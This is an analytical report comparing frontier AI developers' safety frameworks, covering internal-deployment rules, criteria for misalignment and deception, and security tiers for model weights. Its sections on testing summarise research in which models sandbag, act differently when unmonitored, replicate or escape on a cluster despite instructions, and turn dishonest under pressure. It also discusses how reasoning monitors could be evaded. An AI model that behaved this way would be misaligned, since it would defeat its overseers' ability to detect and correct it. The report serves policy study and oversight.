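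*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, recommended that frameworks explicitly cover internal use. It recommended that companies test, before their own staff use a model, whether it schemes (hides its real aims from the people overseeing it) and whether they can control it.

One difficulty with testing models before internal use is that internal use also reveals problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from what it had learned, and then restored limited access. This is a good argument for starting with a small group of employees, and also an argument against relying on tests alone.

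### OpenAI's framework and its staged review

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, but it covers "significant agents deployed only internally" only if they represent a substantial increase in the capability frontier. The research model in the Hugging Face incident was about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the company might have argued that it did not represent such an increase. OpenAI can also bring a model under the framework during development if it forecasts a severe risk, but this provision depends on an accurate forecast.

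OpenAI's rules for internal use at the High threshold depend on the type of risk. For cybersecurity, OpenAI requires "large-scale internal deployment" to have safeguards against a misaligned model, but it gives no number for "large-scale". Its examples include a second AI system that supervises the agent, human approval of the agent's actions, and a log that nobody can edit.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. Under this rule, staff could use a model without any filters even if it helps novices create known pathogens, as long as the company had secured the weights.

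OpenAI rates a model High in AI self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That threshold describes use inside the company almost by definition, yet the only safeguard OpenAI specifies at this level is securing the model's weights.

OpenAI's requirement for safeguards during development, which applies at the Critical threshold, is broader. The company says its approach must withstand malicious insiders, malicious outsiders and the model itself, so in principle it covers theft, staff misuse and harmful autonomous work. But this part of the framework is only a few sentences long and doesn't specify the safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical.

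The planned rewrite was still unfinished in mid-August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) used the existing definition to designate Astra as the company's first Critical model.

OpenAI had to work out the missing safeguards as it went, and decided that protection against unauthorised actions by the model had to apply to internal development as well as to release. Until the summer, it had not monitored all training runs and other uses in which models had access to tools. From 7 August it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including outside reinforcement learning and evaluations. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring, which customers don't see, uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

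The safety reviews OpenAI announced in November are more specific than anything in its framework. According to 日本時事新聞, they assess both the model and its safeguards. The model is isolated from the internet during research, but once deployed internally it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a large change in risk.

Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests how it behaves and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for specific failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to measure how the model tends to act. OpenAI also applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons to staff as to the public, which closes the gap in its framework on biological misuse by employees.

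OpenAI employees who use Codex must generally also use Auto-Review, a tool that assesses risky-looking actions and refers them back to the employee. OpenAI monitors everything frontier models do at this stage, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data out of the company.

OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research, so it isolates models at that stage. It then removes much of that isolation for internal deployment and relies more heavily on alignment, filters and monitoring. How safe this is depends on how hard the review is to pass, and 日本時事新聞's otherwise detailed account gives no pass mark.

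The review is also not part of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has promised to bring its new safeguards together in the rewritten version, but for now its most detailed rules on internal use are in a separate explanation of its practices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy document, is weaker because it says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development, but doesn't oblige the company to assess a model before staff use it.

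### The other American companies

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added rules for internal deployment in version 3.1 of its framework. They apply to models that reach an early-warning level for stealth and situational awareness, the abilities to avoid detection and to understand their own circumstances. According to the Future of Life Institute, the risk assessment for such models must consider high-risk internal uses. If the company finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

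This is a real commitment, but Google DeepMind decides both which uses are high-risk and how much risk is acceptable. The trigger also concerns deception more than misuse, so it could miss an employee who gets help with a weapon from a model that has no stealth capabilities.

Anthropic relies mainly on monitoring its own work. It promises an "eyes on everything" state once its models reach the threshold for automated research. It will then keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. In its regular Risk Reports, it must also review past decisions to deploy covered models internally.

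The Institute notes that Anthropic's policy includes some tougher controls only as recommendations for the whole industry, not as its own commitments: dividing up access within a company, enforcing usage rules against everyone up to the chief executive, and preventing unauthorised changes to models. Anthropic also expects AI systems to do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments. If those systems were deceptive, they could corrupt the evidence that the logs are supposed to provide. The Institute examined version 3.2 of the policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists two later versions, so some of the wording may have changed.

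Meta promises to "regularly assess the potential for catastrophic risk from internal use" of its frontier models. It will summarise the results in an internal-use risk report for the relevant authorities "as appropriate", with faster updates if capabilities rise unusually quickly. Unlike the promises from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, this one involves someone outside the company. However, it only requires Meta to assess and report, and doesn't say what the results would mean for staff using the model. Meta separately promises a preliminary assessment before "controlled deployments", which are limited deployments before a release, but it is unclear whether these include use by its own employees.

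xAI has next to nothing. The Institute found no public plan for monitoring or controlling its models in internal use. The company does list "Internal AI Usage" among the subjects on which it intends to publish information, but telling people about internal use is not the same as limiting it. xAI's test-score limits apply to deployment.

| Developer | Provision on internal use | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
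| OpenAI, framework | Additional safeguards during development | Critical threshold |
| OpenAI, framework | Safeguards against a misaligned model | High cybersecurity threshold, if internal use is "large-scale" |
| OpenAI, separate document | Safety review before staff use | Move from research to internal deployment |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.1) | Risk assessment, then extra safeguards if needed | Early-warning level for stealth and situational awareness |
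| Anthropic (version 3.2) | Central logs, which AI searches for threats | Threshold for automated research |
| Meta (version 2) | Regular assessment and a report to authorities | At regular intervals; report "as appropriate" |
| xAI | Intention to publish information about internal use | No trigger |

The Institute did not grade Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA or Magic. None of their halting conditions is a rule about what staff may do with a model. In a passage METR excerpts, Magic also commits to developing detailed tests for dangerous abilities "prior to deploying frontier coding models". Magic's own engineers have an obvious use for such models, and it is unclear from the passage whether giving them one counts as deploying it.

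### G42, Naver and the Shanghai framework

G42 must pause development when its security falls short. This rule applies before release, so it helps protect an unreleased model from theft, but it does little to stop an employee from misusing the model or an agent from damaging the company's own systems.

Naver's halting condition applies to deployment and doesn't distinguish use by staff from use by customers. A broad reading could include internal tools, but an employee who wanted to start using a model early could just as easily read it as a rule about products.

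Under the Shanghai framework, suspending development in the red zone would necessarily affect unreleased models. The yellow zone's controls on who can use a model could apply to employees as well as customers.

The three documents may cover internal use outside these passages, so it would be premature to list the provision as missing from any of them.

METR's comparison of threat models offers firmer, though indirect, evidence. Six of the nine American frameworks it surveyed (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) list automated AI research as a danger, while G42's and Naver's do not. This danger arises largely inside the developer, because the developer is building the next model. A model that could take over much of G42's research would not cross either of the company's thresholds unless it was also dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Naver's framework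 does list loss of control, which could begin during internal use.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment, what testing they required before it, and which safeguards they required during it. "Broad" meant that many teams had access to the model for normal work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the wider survey.

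OpenAI answered that outside testers finished only after broad internal deployment, while another American company said its outside tests came first. The Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad use. The November review partly follows this advice, since OpenAI now runs its own tests before staff get access. But 日本時事新聞 reports that third-party testing still takes place at the stage before public release. The question about timing did not apply to Z.ai, which had commissioned no outside tests.

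On required testing, OpenAI wrote its own answer instead of choosing a standard one. It said that internal deployment becomes a concern in its own right once models reach High cybersecurity capability, and that it was speeding up work on evaluations, safeguards and procedures. It also described a system that monitors its internal coding agents by reading their full conversations, including their reasoning. Anthropic was vaguer, saying that its safeguards depended on the product, the type of harm and the use.

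Z.ai gave more definite answers. It said it had formal risk management for internal deployment, covering situational awareness, scheming, AI research and offensive cyber ability, with less stringent requirements than for external deployment. It also selected four safeguards:

- measures against misuse while the model is running, including for biological and cyber risks;
- logs of all inputs and outputs, which it keeps for at least 30 days;
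- analysis of all internal interactions for abnormal activity;
- live monitoring, with automatic editing or replacement of suspicious outputs.

Z.ai did not select a fifth option, which was to give staff time-limited access to helpful-only models only if they apply with a legitimate research need. Of the measures offered, this one most directly addresses misuse by employees.

The Institute credits Z.ai with "internal-deployment threat mitigation" for the practices it reported in these answers, even though the company has no framework. The Institute found no public plan from Z.ai for monitoring or controlling models in internal use. Its reviewers gave the company an F for existential safety, the category that includes such plans, partly because Z.ai has published so little.

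Z.ai's survey answers do not commit it to anything. It ticked descriptions that the Institute had written, and it can change its practice without revising any public document. Its answer on testing is hard to interpret, because "less stringent" compares its internal requirements with an external standard that it has never published. Still, the answers suggest that Z.ai has thought about internal deployment, recognises several of the same dangers as the American companies, and has at least some measures against them.

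xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not return the survey, and the Institute found no public plan from any of them either. Z.ai's better showing than DeepSeek or Alibaba on this point may therefore owe as much to its willingness to answer as to any difference in what the three companies do.

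## Misalignment and deception as named risks

Several of the rules for internal use exist to contain misaligned models, so a developer that follows them needs a way to recognise one. Many frameworks name loss of control as a concern, but far fewer include a criterion for it, a test for whether a model meets that criterion, and a response if it does.

Misalignment fits this scheme less easily than biological weapons do. When evaluators test whether a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, they can ignore the model's aims, because a malicious user would supply the bad intentions. The danger from a misaligned model depends on its tendencies as well as its capabilities. Tests of those tendencies are least reliable when they matter most, because a model that deceives its developer might also behave well whenever it detects a test.

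Developers can partly avoid this problem by testing a model's abilities instead of its aims. If a model is unable to evade oversight, its aims matter much less. Google DeepMind relies mainly on this reasoning, xAI measures how a model tends to behave, and researchers in Shanghai have tried both approaches.

### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind comes closest of all the companies to having a criterion, a test and a response. Version 3.0 of its framework came out on 22 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). That version has capability thresholds for misalignment as well as for misuse and machine-learning research.

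The misalignment thresholds concern instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out what would help it reach a goal, which could include hiding from its overseers. They combine situational awareness with stealth, at two levels:

- At Level 1, a model has enough of both abilities that Google DeepMind cannot rule out its seriously undermining human control unless the company adds safeguards.
- At Level 2, the company cannot rule this out even if an automated system monitors the model's written reasoning.

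Google DeepMind considers automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning a reasonable safeguard at Level 1, because complicated deception takes planning and a model at this stage probably has to do much of that planning in text. A Level 2 model could cause harm despite the monitor, for instance because it can plan without writing the plan down. The company has no established safeguard for Level 2 and treats finding one as a research problem.

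Because both levels depend on what Google DeepMind cannot rule out, the company has to show that a model lacks the abilities rather than wait for evidence that the model has misused them. This can cause false alarms, since even a well-behaved model would reach Level 1 if it were capable enough. Google DeepMind also decides for itself how much stealth is too much, and it has described this part of its framework as exploratory.

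### The other American companies

OpenAI's framework has no capability threshold for misalignment. Its three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI separately lists sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), autonomous replication, and undermining safeguards as research categories, which it intends to study but has set no thresholds for.

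OpenAI's framework addresses misalignment mainly through the safeguards it requires for internal use of models that reach the High cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI can meet this requirement by arguing, for example, that the model reliably follows instructions or that oversight would catch misbehaviour. But a model that was good at deception and poor at hacking would not trigger the requirement. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invoked its cybersecurity threshold, although the incident was at least as much a failure of control.

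Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy dealt with misalignment under its threshold for automated AI research. If a model reached that threshold, the company had to make a case that it had identified the main risks from misaligned goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. Version 3 is more direct and describes a sabotage threshold for models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive systems, and that have at least a moderate ability to act alone and use subterfuge.

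This criterion depends partly on how people use a model, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access. That is sensible, because a deceptive model with no access to anything important can do little. Anthropic responds mostly by arguing in its Risk Reports that the danger is acceptable, which is weaker than requiring a fixed safeguard.

xAI names loss of control as one of its two major categories of risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) identifies the company's MASK limit as its threshold for that category. MASK first puts a neutral question to a model to establish what it treats as true. It then puts the model under pressure to state something else, and evaluators check whether the two answers conflict.

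This criterion is clear, but it measures something related to loss of control rather than loss of control itself. A model might give false answers when an operator pushes it to, yet be unable to escape supervision, or it might answer every MASK question honestly and still disable a monitor that got in the way of its task.

Meta's coverage has grown the most. Its old framework dealt only with cybersecurity and with chemical and biological risks. *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* adds loss of control as a third domain for which Meta defines catastrophic outcomes. Meta's older threshold, whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, suits a human attacker who may need help to succeed. It makes much less sense when the model itself is the threat, so the new domain needs a different test.

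The remaining American frameworks contain little about misalignment or deception. METR lists "advanced autonomy" among Microsoft's covered threats and automated AI research among Amazon's, but neither misalignment nor deception for either company. Both companies measure how much a model can do by itself. NVIDIA covers cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and large-scale discrimination, and considers a model's autonomy only when deciding which risks apply. Magic includes autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps itself running.

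| Document | Relevant risk it names | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Misalignment | Two levels of stealth and situational awareness |
| Anthropic (version 3) | Sabotage by a model | Heavy reliance, broad access and some capacity for subterfuge |
| OpenAI (version 2) | AI self-improvement | Usefulness to AI research; none for misalignment |
| xAI | Loss of control | Dishonesty below one in two on MASK |
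| Meta (version 2) | Loss of control | Catastrophic outcomes that Meta defines |
| Microsoft | Advanced autonomy | Level of capability |
| Amazon | Automated AI research | Level of capability |
| Magic | Autonomous replication; AI research | Illustrative levels of capability |
| NVIDIA | None | None |
| **G42** | None | None |
| **Naver** | Loss of control | None; regular evaluations |
| **Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI** | Deception; uncontrolled AI research; self-replication | Yellow and red lines |

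Even the more detailed American provisions are weak on what a company would do. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes safeguards against loss of control as "vastly underdeveloped" and finds that companies typically offer open research directions instead. Google DeepMind's Level 2 is an example.

### G42 and Naver

G42 calls the biological and cyber threats in its framework an "initial list", so it may intend to add others, but for now it has no criterion for misalignment. Meta, a far larger developer whose framework covered nearly the same risks, also had none until April 2026, so the omission was not distinctively non-Western.

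Naver names loss of control as a risk and responds mainly with a schedule for evaluating its systems. It aims to do this every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. It uses computing power as a rough indicator of performance, since larger systems are usually more capable.

A schedule like this could catch a sudden jump in ability between releases. But Naver has not defined how much autonomy or deception would count as dangerous, and METR found no capability threshold of any kind in Naver's framework. Naver could therefore carry out every evaluation on time without any result obliging it to act. xAI has roughly the opposite problem, because its limit is exact but applies to a narrow measure.

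### The Shanghai criteria

The framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI goes well beyond G42's and Naver's, and beyond several American ones. It treats strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication as separate risks. For each, the researchers set the yellow and red lines by considering the setting in which a model operates, the source of the threat and the abilities the model would need.

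The Shanghai researchers use "uncontrolled AI research" to describe a model that appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others during its own development. American frameworks refer instead to "automated AI research", and OpenAI and Amazon are concerned with how much a model could speed up that work. The Shanghai category is thus closer to Google DeepMind's misalignment levels than to anything in Amazon's framework.

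In July 2026, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, a testing project separate from the framework, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In May, the newsletter had summarised the platform's first-quarter results, which showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

### Testing for dishonesty and sandbagging

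The laboratory applied its criteria in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report it published alongside the framework that July. It tested 18 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The deception tests covered 21 variants because some models ran both with and without extended reasoning.

The laboratory tested for dishonesty with MASK, the same benchmark as xAI. It calculated how often a model's answer under pressure matched its earlier neutral answer, excluding cases where either was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest for honesty, at 94%, and DeepSeek-V3 lowest, at 45%. Larger models were not consistently more honest. Llama 3.1 scored 56% in both its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions, although the larger one was more factually accurate.

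The laboratory based its proposed yellow line, an honesty score of 40%, on the variants' own results, so it is not surprising that every variant cleared it. With this line, a model could be dishonest in 59% of cases and remain in the green zone. Six of the 21 variants, including both DeepSeek models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored below 50% and would have failed xAI's stricter test if xAI calculates dishonesty the same way.

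Its sandbagging test used 200 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. The researchers told each model to get a particular share of the answers right, such as 25%, and repeated this for eight targets. They treated a model that could hit the targets as a greater risk. On targets below its normal accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 missed by 11 percentage points on average, while Alibaba's QwQ-32B missed by 56.

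This test shows which models can hide their ability on request, but not which would do so without an instruction. The models that follow instructions best also tend to look worst on it. It is still useful as a test of ability, because a model that cannot control its own score would find it hard to fake weakness convincingly.

The scoring formula printed in the report also doesn't match the reported results. It cannot give a safety score below about 0.85, yet the laboratory set the yellow line at 0.4 and reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were close to it. The researchers presumably used a different formula, and nobody else can apply this yellow line until they correct the printed one.

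### Behaviour with and without monitoring

To test for uncontrolled AI research, the laboratory gave models a reason to behave differently when monitored. It told each model that advancing its own capabilities was central to its purpose and that safety training might hold this back. It then labelled the stage as either evaluation, in which developers monitored the answers, or deployment, in which they did not. The researchers tried to trick the model into producing harmful content at both stages and compared the success rates.

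Most models behaved about the same or slightly more safely without monitoring. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, against which multi-turn attacks succeeded 13% of the time with monitoring and 35% without it. Against GPT-4o, their success rate fell from 28% with monitoring to 10% without it.

In a second experiment, models judged whether answers to safety questions were safe. A model protecting its own progress might label more answers safe when it expected its developers to use the labels in further safety training. Almost none did, and most became stricter under monitoring. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, labelled 35% of answers safe when monitored and 62% when not.

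The laboratory's verdict on DeepSeek-R1 is inconsistent. The yellow line was a safety score of 0.8, and the 22-point gap gives the model a score of 0.78. In the detailed discussion, the laboratory places the model below the line in the first experiment, but in the report's summary it states that no model crossed the yellow line for this risk. The researchers seem to have given more weight to the second experiment, which they considered closer to real AI development. A company adopting the framework would need a rule for such cases, or it could discount whichever test its model failed.

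### Self-replication

The laboratory ran its self-replication test on Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines. An agent built on each model operated an online service, which the researchers overloaded. They told the agent to restore the service and gave it a manual of standard commands, but they did not ask it to copy itself. They ran ten trials per model.

Running more copies is a normal way to relieve an overloaded service, and a human engineer might well do the same, so the replication rate alone is hard to interpret. The over-scaling rate is more informative. It is the share of trials in which an agent launched more than the three copies it needed.

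| Model | Honesty score on MASK | Trials with replication | Trials with over-scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 79% | 90% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71% | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 100% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48% | 50% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45% | 100% | 10% |

The safety score combines replication, over-scaling and the total number of copies. A model that replicated every time but never over-scaled would score at least 0.5, above the yellow line of 0.4. Several Qwen models, including Qwen2.5 72B, scored below the line, and the laboratory placed them in the yellow zone.

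The researchers then tested four models with an instruction not to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. o4-mini's replication rate fell from 90% to 20%, then rose to 30% when the researchers also threatened to shut down and replace an agent that failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating under both conditions. Qwen3 32B, without extended reasoning, continued in 90% of trials.

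Claude Sonnet 4 replicated in every trial, even after it was told not to. The laboratory still judged its risk minimal because it never made more copies than it needed. That judgment seems generous. If the worry is that a model ignores limits set by people, replicating against an instruction should count for more than the number of copies.

The models also differed in what they copied. The closed models ran on their developers' servers, so their agents copied only the surrounding software, not the weights. For those models, the test provides little evidence about whether they could escape their developer's control.

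No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory conceded that its methods could not properly assess those lines for these three risks. A model would cross the self-replication red line if it spread without permission on a scale that seriously disrupted digital infrastructure, and a small test cluster cannot show whether it would. The researchers want experts to judge such cases. Only the yellow lines have tests, so the framework's strongest response, suspending development or deployment, has no measurable trigger for misalignment.

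### The February 2026 update

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added thirteen newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, as well as models from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai.

A new deception experiment examined how a developer might accidentally make a model dishonest. Researchers trained four open-weight models on data containing errors, then tested them on unrelated questions from the MASK benchmark. When just 1% of the training examples contained medical errors, dishonesty on one part of the benchmark rose by about 30 percentage points for Qwen3 235B and 24 for ByteDance's Seed-OSS 36B. Cleaner data reduced the effect but did not remove it. This is a good reason to test for dishonesty after each round of training, even when the model has not become more capable.

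The study also tested agents that store past successes in memory and reuse them. In customer-service cases, this memory raised GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses from 0% to 100%. Unsafe responses in these tests included offering unauthorised refunds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields tested, with or without the memory. Most of the other models, both Chinese and American, became much less safe with it.

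In another test, agents that looked for code online adopted malicious code in 82% to 95% of cases. A safety reminder reduced the rate to about 3% for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made almost no difference for Seed-OSS 36B or Moonshot's Kimi K2. Grok-4 still adopted the code 70% of the time, so the difference was not simply between American and Chinese models.

For self-replication, Liu and colleagues returned to the older models and tested 21 variants. They told each agent to keep its service available while an automated process repeatedly shrank it. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate deployment that the process did not control. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning did this in 70% of trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%, while fourteen variants never succeeded.

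The researchers describe this as escape under a threat of termination. But they had also told the agent to keep the service running, so a high success rate could reflect competence and obedience as much as any drive for self-preservation. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most excess copies, 90 across its trials, but succeeded in only 20% of those trials.

Liu and colleagues assign none of these new deception, research or replication results to a green, yellow or red zone. They conclude more generally that current risks are manageable. A developer can learn a lot from their experiments about how models fail, but not what the framework would require it to do.

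### Research institutes and companies

Chinese researchers are studying misalignment. The Shanghai laboratory took MASK from American researchers, added its own tests and ran them on models from both countries. Some of the laboratory's yellow lines are too lenient or badly specified, but NVIDIA has no comparable criterion, and xAI has only one numerical criterion. The gap between China and the US is small in research but much larger in what companies have promised to do with that research.

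Google DeepMind can develop a test for stealth and commit itself to act on the result, while Shanghai AI Laboratory can only publish its results and hope that companies respond. Among Chinese companies, Z.ai reported that its internal risk management covers scheming, and Concordia AI has described DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of its success. But neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek has published a criterion for when it considers a model too deceptive to use.

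The American companies also vary widely. A Chinese developer without a misalignment criterion is well behind Google DeepMind but not far behind NVIDIA. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing overall grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, one company each from the US, China and Europe.

The Shanghai framework places Qwen2.5 72B in its yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Alibaba, the model's Chinese developer, has not adopted the framework and had already released the weights for anyone to download.

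## Security tiers for model weights

Alibaba deliberately released the weights of Qwen2.5 72B. If someone steals weights that a developer has kept private, the result is much the same. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't filter or monitor its use, ban accounts or shut it down. They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

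Under a system of security tiers, a developer must protect a model's weights against a particular class of attacker once the model reaches a capability threshold. More dangerous models require protection against stronger classes of attacker.

### What a thief gains

RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost, along with the work of collecting data and improving algorithms. The thief still needs to know the model's architecture, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and it may be possible to work it out from them. Beyond that, the thief needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

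Weights are easier to guard than most of an AI company's secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice. Few employees need to read the full file, and the rest can use the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it. Even so, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

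### RAND's five levels

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Magic all refer to security levels from the same RAND report. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It divided attackers into five classes by their resources, then asked experts to rate how feasible each method would be for each class, from 1 to 5.

A security level is the protection a system needs against the class of attacker with the same number. Defences against an attack method start at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use it. For example, eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest, so defences against them start at Level 4 or 5.

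*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes three of the levels. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, Level 3 defends against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and Level 5 is for a developer that a nation state has made a priority target. Level 5 would change how a company works. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities in which some connections carry data in only one direction, and accepts limited connectivity and fixed software as trade-offs.

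The evidence for the upper levels is weaker. RAND's experts mostly agreed about less capable attackers but differed much more about states, whose most advanced operations rarely become public. RAND also mostly assumed that a state attacker would be foreign, and warned that weights would be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations. It named no countries, but the warning matters when comparing developers across political systems, because defences against foreign spies offer little protection if a developer's own government wants the weights.

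### A worked example from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties thresholds to RAND's security levels and explains why. The company runs "early warning evaluations" on its models, and a result above an alert threshold indicates that a model may soon reach a critical level of capability. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches that level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

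The company recommends "Security level 2+" for such a model. This starts from RAND's Level 2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These include background checks on staff with sensitive access, checks for tampering with training data, and a 24-hour incident response team.

Google DeepMind chose this level by weighing two considerations. Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a leak could be very damaging. But the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it.

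The second consideration is weaker than it looks, because the thief and the weapon-maker need not be the same person. A capable criminal group could steal the weights and sell them or post them online. The extra measures in Level 2+ reduce this risk, but the company's reasoning still depends heavily on who would use the model rather than who could steal it.

Google DeepMind recommends Level 3 security for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development. It recommends Level 4 for one that could automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at a comparable cost. An attacker with enough computing power could use such a model to build much more powerful ones, so the company considers exceptional security justified even though it would slow innovation. It adds that the whole field must adopt Level 4.

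All of these levels are recommendations, and Google DeepMind may settle for less, for example if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities. There is little point in guarding what anyone can download elsewhere, but this means a capable open-weight model from a company such as Z.ai could lower the security that Google DeepMind considers necessary for its own models.

The framework's previous version recommended plain Level 2 for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so the company has raised its standard in all three areas. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) noted that the earlier text did not specify the measures needed to reach each level. Version 3.1 gives examples, but it still adopts RAND's goals without committing the company to RAND's detailed benchmarks.

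### Anthropic, OpenAI and the other American companies

Anthropic used to be more explicit about attackers. Version 2.2 of its policy required the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard for models that reached certain thresholds. The standard had to protect the weights against most attacks by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The company also had to plan audits that included independent testing by expert attackers.

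That edition also narrowed the standard by excluding sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological and chemical threats it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft. Anthropic's argument does not account for one employee stealing the weights and publishing them, which would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

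In its current policy, version 3.4, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that the whole industry adopt RAND's Level 4 for two more dangerous kinds of model, those that could replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons and those that could automate research, but it does not promise to do so alone. It does promise "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers.

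Anthropic's reason is that a list of controls for future models would be too rigid. It prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should make and which attackers that argument should cover. This gives the company room to adapt, but outsiders now know only the minimum security Anthropic has promised, not what it must add for a more dangerous model.

According to METR's excerpts, OpenAI requires six kinds of security practice at its High threshold: threat modelling, layered defences, access management, secure software development, operational security, and auditing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, notes that High triggers security controls in all three of the company's risk categories. OpenAI had still not specified its responses to the Critical threshold, so it had only one defined tier in August 2026, when it said it could not rule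 out Critical cyber abilities in Astra.

OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework describes the controls in more detail. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires more than one person to approve access, limits how quickly anyone can query the model's parameters, and screens staff. It doesn't scale these measures to its risk tiers or specify which attackers they should stop.

Weight security also has to deal with a model that tries to escape on its own. Google DeepMind lists this among the dangers its measures should address but concedes that RAND did not design its security levels, which rank human attackers, for this purpose. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in. Those changes restrict what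 a model can reach.

Among the remaining companies, Microsoft is the clearest about whom it wants to keep out. At its High level, security should stop most cybercrime groups and insiders. Magic promises to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* requires stronger access controls at both High and Critical. Only at Critical, the tier for its most dangerous models, does Meta limit its promise to prevent theft to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". METR also credits Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA with weight security.

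| Developer | What triggers stronger security | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (version 3.1) | Weapons, cyberattack or manipulation threshold | Level 2+ |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.1) | Faster AI research; automated AI research | Level 3; Level 4 |
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better |
| OpenAI (version 2) | High threshold; Critical threshold | Six kinds of practice; unspecified |
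| Microsoft | High threshold | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders |
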